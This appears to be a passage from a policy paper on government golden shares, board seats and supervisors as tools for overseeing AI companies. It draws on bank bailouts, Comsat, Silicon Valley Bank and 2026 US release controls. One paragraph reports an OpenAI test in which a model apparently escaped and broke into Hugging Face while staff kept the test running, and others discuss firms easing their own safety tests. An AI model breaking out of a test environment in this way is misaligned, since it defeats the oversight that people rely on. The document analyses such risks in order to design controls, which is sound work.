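The director would already have to approve formal changes to the safety policy, so the third trigger would mostly catch companies that kept the same policy but applied it more loosely.

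A golden share's effect would also depend on which organization issued it. Omarova would have the top company in each group issue the share, but OpenAI's top organization is a nonprofit foundation, which has no shareholders. A share in OpenAI's commercial company would bring a seat on that company's board but not on the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. Congress would have to create a separate right to sit on that committee. For Google DeepMind, the issuer would be Alphabet, whose board also oversees search and advertising and is further from decisions about individual models.

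The reliability of the evaluation trigger would depend on who ran the tests. Bank supervisors set the capital rules and rate the banks, whereas AI companies design many of their own safety tests and decide what counts as failing. If failure meant losing control of a release, managers would have a reason to run fewer tests or make them easier. Congress could reduce this incentive by having outside evaluators run the most important tests and by treating a missing test as a failed one. It could also follow Omarova in responding more severely to problems that the company had not reported itself.

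The incident trigger could be too slow. In the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, staff let the test continue despite suspicious activity and resumed it after a server crash, all within ten days. A board that met every few months would have missed this. Even a director who could call an emergency meeting would first have had to hear about the problem, and the corporation would then have had to consult other regulators before using its powers. An automatic pause would work better. Staff would have to stop the test as soon as they found signs of an escape, and the government's director would decide only whether it could restart.

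Internal use is the most serious gap. A veto over releases doesn't stop employees from using an unreleased model to write code or run experiments. Omarova's veto covers decisions by the board and shareholders, but at AI companies managers usually decide how to use unreleased models. After a trigger, the government's directors could take control of the board and give managers orders, but by then a model might have caused damage they could not undo. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is often harder to repair than a capital shortfall at a bank.

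The simplest remedy would be to require the director's consent before the company first used a highly capable model internally. That would bring the government into a routine decision at a company whose staff want to use new models immediately. The government would need a technical team that could answer within days, because one part-time director could not judge each model alone.

### Political use and stagnation

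R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes government shares in AI companies partly because people form opinions using information from AI models. It fears that officials would use their influence to change models' output about politics. It sees the Granite City intervention as an early warning, since the government used its special rights to overrule a business decision.

The U.S. Steel share lacks most of the safeguards that Omarova proposed. The president holds it directly, and his appointees lose their roles if they leave the government. No independent corporation decides when to use the veto, and no outside panel audits those decisions. The U.S. Steel share is therefore weak evidence that Omarova's version would fail. But it is the only golden share the US government has created, and it suggests that golden shares might be much more political in practice than in Omarova's design.

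Omarova's safeguards also leave the government too much freedom after a trigger. It could veto any decision, with no deadline, and shareholders would have to prove bad faith to win a lawsuit. Belgium's ministers had much less freedom. For AI, a law could limit the veto to decisions about dangerous capabilities, security and internal use, and forbid using it to influence a model's political content. Courts could then check whether a veto fell within those limits. The limits would remove some of the flexibility Omarova wanted for unexpected crises, but they are worthwhile because of an AI company's influence over public debate.

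R Street also argues that government ownership makes technology companies stagnate, and gives three European examples. Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large stake, protected its old copper network while Germany fell behind in broadband. At Airbus, France and Germany fought over which country's workers would bear job cuts after the A380 airliner ran more than two years late. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares to defeat a proposal to give every share one vote.

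These were all ordinary stakes, whose owners gain when a company protects its profits, rather than golden shares of the kind Omarova describes. A $1 share with no dividends removes that motive. The cases are also mixed. A fully private telephone company might also have protected its copper network, and R Street acknowledges that Airbus became a successful rival to Boeing. The Airbus dispute is the most relevant, because politicians there cared about jobs as well as profits, and they could use a golden share for the same purpose.

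There is more direct evidence of the drawbacks at U.S. Steel. Labor experts told Bloomberg Law (in an article republished by Portside) that government review makes it harder for the company to adjust its investment plans when conditions change, and could slow wage negotiations. Omarova's share should interfere less in ordinary business because it would not affect most decisions until a trigger occurred, whereas the consent rights at U.S. Steel apply all the time.

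Investors might still demand a higher return for the risk of losing control. Omarova replies that any general fear of nationalization would fade, and that a higher cost of capital would be appropriate if it reflected the danger a company posed to others. This answer is reasonable for a company taking serious risks with public safety, but less convincing for a careful company whose investors fear political interference.

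Activating the powers could also cause a crisis. Omarova acknowledges that creditors and investors might flee a bank once the government stepped in. Anthropic's public shareholders could react the same way, and employees could leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Officials who expected this might hesitate to use their strongest powers. Smaller powers, such as pausing one test or delaying one model, would be easier to use early.

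## What government directors and outside supervisors have achieved

Governments have put directors on the boards of private companies for decades, but researchers have seldom measured what those directors did. The best measurements come from the US bank rescue that began in 2008.

### The threat of government directors at rescued banks

Between October 2008 and December 2009, the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks through its Capital Purchase Program. Most of the banks gave it preferred stock, which paid a fixed dividend every quarter. If a bank missed six dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two voting directors. *The carrot and the stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2024) studied whether banks tried to avoid these directors and what happened at the banks that got them.

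*The Carrot and the Stick*, a summary by Pezone, one of the study's authors, reports that 195 of the 572 banks in the sample missed at least one payment. The researchers counted how many missed payments each bank had outstanding at the end of each quarter. If managers did not care about government directors, the number of cases should have fallen smoothly as the number of missed payments rose. Instead, there were 3.4% fewer cases of five missed payments than of four, but 24% fewer cases of six than of five.

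Other penalties began before the sixth missed payment. For most banks, one missed payment blocked dividends to ordinary shareholders, three brought closer monitoring, and after five the Treasury could ask to send an observer, which several banks refused. Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Carrot and the Stick*, a working paper version of the study, that only the threat of government-appointed directors began at six. They also tracked how each bank's total of missed payments changed in the following quarter. The total rose by one if the bank skipped another payment, stayed the same if it paid on time, and fell if it caught up on old payments.

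| Payments already missed | Average change in the next quarter |
|---|---|
| One to three | +0.77 to +0.80 |
| Four | +0.64 |
| Five | +0.42 |
| Six | +0.77 |

The authors explain this pattern with a simple model of a manager who values running the bank without government directors. The manager chooses e, the probability that the bank can pay, and raising it takes effort that costs ke²/2. The best choice is

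e = β(Vₙ − Vₙ₊₁)/k

where Vₙ is the value to the manager of running a bank with n missed payments, β is the weight the manager gives to the next quarter, and k measures how costly effort is. The gap between Vₙ and Vₙ₊₁ widens as the bank approaches six, because each further miss makes it likelier that the manager will lose control. Past six, the manager in the model has nothing left to protect and stops trying.

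The threat of Treasury-appointed directors also seems to have made banks safer. In 2013 the Treasury announced that it would no longer appoint directors. Pezone reports that banks with fewer than six missed payments then let their capital ratios fall, leaving them with less of their own funds, relative to their assets, to absorb losses.

The dismissal of Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit, offers weaker evidence. Citigroup had agreed to bring in new independent directors in 2009 as part of its rescue, and one of them, the chairman, forced Pandit out in October 2012. Among banks that already faced a possible Treasury appointment to their boards, two bought their way out of the program in the two years before his dismissal and fifteen did so in the two years after. However, these numbers are small, and the Treasury had not formally chosen Citigroup's directors.

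### What the directors changed

The Treasury appointed directors at only 16 of the 162 banks that became eligible. Mücke and colleagues could match 12 of the 16 with similar banks in the program that had no Treasury directors. They compared the two groups over nine years, centered on the year of the appointment:

- Bad loans fell by 3.4 percentage points as a share of all loans, relative to the comparison banks.
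- Return on assets, a measure of profit, rose by about 1.1 percentage points.
- Chief executives' pay fell by roughly a quarter, although their risk of losing their jobs did not clearly change.
- Capital ratios showed no detectable change.

The Treasury favored larger banks when appointing directors, and the banks it chose had somewhat worse loans and profits than the comparison banks, so they may have improved more because they had more room to recover. The two groups had followed similar trends before the appointments, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Pezone says the study cannot support a definitive causal claim. In the 2021 draft, Mücke and colleagues wrote that the appointments "led to" better performance, but in the abstract of the published version they wrote "associated with."

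Managers might also have improved results just to get rid of the directors. But of the 26 directors the Treasury appointed, 16 stayed on the board after their bank left the program and no longer had to keep them. Only three left before or immediately after the exit, and the other seven were at banks that merged or went bankrupt. Shareholders apparently found most of the directors useful, even if chief executives had not wanted them.

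These results are better evidence for threatening to appoint a government director than for giving every AI company one. Even the threat might work differently in AI, because companies run many of their own safety tests and could make them easier to pass, whereas the Treasury knew at once when a dividend had not arrived.

The directors also had a different task, which was to act in the interests of the bank and all its shareholders. A healthier bank was good for both shareholders and the Treasury. A public-interest director at an AI company might have to support a delay that protected outsiders but cost shareholders money, a choice the study did not test. Several years of good financial results also would not show whether a director had reduced the risk of a rare disaster.

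### Presidential directors at Comsat and Fannie Mae

The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, is closer to the AI proposals because its government directors had permanent seats at a company developing a new technology. Congress authorized it in 1962 to own and run the American part of a global satellite system. U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* made it a for-profit company, not a government agency. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-3*, which amended the 1962 act, the president appointed three of its 15 directors to three-year terms, with Senate approval. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected six, and the other shareholders six, according to the White House (1975).

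The presidential seats began as a political compromise. Some senators wanted to leave the satellites largely to the telephone company AT&T, while others wanted government ownership. Lee Loevinger, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested letting the president appoint some of the directors. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), he said this probably did as much as anything to break the deadlock. He had no particular kind of appointee in mind and thought "public interest" was too vague to describe their job. By 1985 he believed that such arrangements could not preserve a particular interest for generations, and that it was an illusion to think they could.

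*Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) recorded early concerns that, with government-appointed directors on Comsat's board, the United States might find it hard to disclaim responsibility for the company's actions abroad, and small investors might think the government had endorsed its shares. A government that put a director on an AI company's board could face the same problems after an accident.

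Presidents mostly chose prominent people from business and organized labor for the board of the Communications Satellite Corporation. President Johnson's first appointees included Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors. George Meany, the leader of the AFL-CIO union federation, also held a seat. After Meany died, President Carter nominated another AFL-CIO leader, Thomas R. Donahue, to replace him (Carter, *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue To Be a Member*, 1980). President Reagan chose Justin Dart, a food and consumer goods executive (Reagan Library, *Nomination of Justin Dart To Be a Member of the Board*, 1982). These appointees knew how to run large organizations, but none was a satellite specialist.

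There is little evidence that the government-appointed directors changed Comsat's decisions, although the board had many chances to intervene. Until about 1979, managers needed its approval to spend more than $100,000. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Breslow, Comsat's corporate secretary, said the board worked by consensus and usually settled problems before a vote. One of the few open dissenters he remembered was a Comsat executive who opposed a joint venture with IBM.

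Breslow had also heard that the first board, before his time, disagreed over which bank should handle Comsat's share transfers. New York was the sensible location, but a director who ran a Chicago bank insisted that his bank get the work, and it did. Breslow called the result a disaster for the company. The president had appointed that entire board, so this is the clearest known example of a presidential appointee using his influence, and he used it to benefit his own business. Later presidential directors may have had influence that left no trace, since the board worked out most disagreements in private.

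The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated Comsat from outside, left much clearer evidence of its influence. David Acheson became Comsat's general counsel in 1967. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with David C. Acheson* (1985), he recalled that the FCC questioned whether new satellites were worth their cost and whether the technology was reliable enough. Comsat's managers feared that the FCC would end up overseeing everything, including salaries. The two sides fought into the early 1970s before their relationship stabilized.

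The FCC also helped resolve a conflict on the board. AT&T was a Comsat shareholder, customer and competitor. ITT, another communications company, had a director who used board meetings to complain when Comsat opposed ITT's undersea cables. ITT sold its shares on its own initiative. AT&T sold in 1973, after the FCC said it could not expand into domestic satellite services while it owned Comsat stock. Acheson described the struggle over AT&T's exit as one between AT&T and the FCC.

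However, Acheson said Comsat looked for new lines of business partly to escape regulation by the FCC. An AI regulator that covered only public releases could similarly encourage companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. A director's responsibilities cover the whole company, so a government director could at least ask about those models.

The president could appoint five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, the mortgage finance company. In *Fannie Mae Facade*, its regulator, OFHEO, criticized the company for manipulating its earnings and told it to strengthen board oversight. According to OFHEO's full report, the directors had failed to keep themselves "sufficiently informed" or to act independently of the chairman, Franklin Raines. The case shows that presidential appointees do not guarantee an alert board. Because the criticism concerned the board as a whole, it is not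 evidence that those appointees did worse than the other directors.

### Bank supervisors and Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies inspect a bank's records, question its managers, rate its condition and tell its board what to fix. If the bank does not comply, the agencies can issue binding orders. Examiners are not members of the board, so they have no vote on it and owe the bank no duty of loyalty.

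The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tested this system. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Many customers had deposits larger than the insurance limit, and the bank failed when they rushed to withdraw their money. The government then protected all the deposits.

At a congressional hearing that May, Representative Ayanna Pressley argued that a government director could have helped. She cited the Federal Reserve's own report on the collapse, which blamed executives for "textbook" failures in managing interest rate risk, and regulators for failing to understand how serious the problem was or respond appropriately (Office of Congresswoman Ayanna Pressley, *Amid Bank Failures, Pressley Highlights Golden Share Proposal to Mitigate Financial Mismanagement*, 2023). Pressley thought a director with a public mandate would have been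 better placed to spot the problem early and press for a remedy.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, replied that the bank's directors already had a duty to oversee its risks and had failed to do so. Supervisors had identified the interest rate risk and cited the bank for it. Barr began to explain what the supervisors had not done, but Pressley was running out of time and cut him off.

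The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had objected to the same idea when Omarova proposed it in an earlier newspaper essay. It argued that a government director would be "just another version of what we already have," with a federal official on the board instead of at the Federal Reserve. It also doubted that any individual could reliably tell when a bank was heading for trouble.

Cato is right that the bank did not need another official to discover the risk, since supervisors had already found it. But a director would have been better placed than an examiner to ask the chief executive at every meeting why the problem remained, and might have persuaded other directors to act. Those discussions could also have helped officials understand how serious the danger was. One director still could not have forced the bank to sell its bonds or raise more capital.

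Omarova's golden share would have given the government more power once a trigger occurred, but the choice of trigger would have mattered. Cato says the bank had as much equity and liquidity as the largest banks, or more, through at least 2022. If so, a trigger based on low capital might not have been met in time. A deadline for fixing problems that supervisors had already cited would have been more useful, especially if missing it automatically restricted the bank's growth.

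### Government control over AI releases in 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop an AI release without a seat on the company's board. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

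A single government director could hardly have done the same. The director would have needed three allies on Anthropic's seven-member board, which does not normally vote on releases, whereas the Commerce Department did not have to persuade any board members.

Its power was much less predictable than a bank supervisor's, though. Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November. Without that information, companies cannot easily plan for the rules, and the public cannot tell whether officials are treating competitors alike. Adding a director chosen by the same administration would not solve these problems.

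Proposals for a dedicated AI regulator would give such powers a clearer legal basis. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and could audit them. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would instead have the Department of Energy run a testing program and would bar developers who do not take part from deploying advanced models.

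A regulator could also require the same test of every company. If a government director persuaded one company to wait, its rivals could go ahead, and a delay coordinated across several boards could violate antitrust law. Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons and could let the courts review them.

A board seat has its greatest advantage before there is a finished model to test. Directors can question the security budget, the plan for the next training run or the rules for using models internally, if managers bring those matters to the board. A regulator could get some of the same information by placing examiners inside the company and requiring notice before the company first uses a new model internally. The examiners could report what they learned to their agency, while an ordinary director's duty of confidentiality could prevent this. But examiners would not normally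 join the discussion or vote when the board chose between a faster launch and more safety work.

The bank rescue suggests a way to combine government directors with outside supervision. Congress could create a regulator and let it appoint a director only at a company that repeatedly broke a simple rule, such as a deadline for reporting serious incidents or a duty to admit examiners. A refusal to admit examiners, like a missed dividend, is hard to dispute. An unreported incident is easier to hide, so the regulator would need its own access to the company's records for the threat of appointing a director to be effective.
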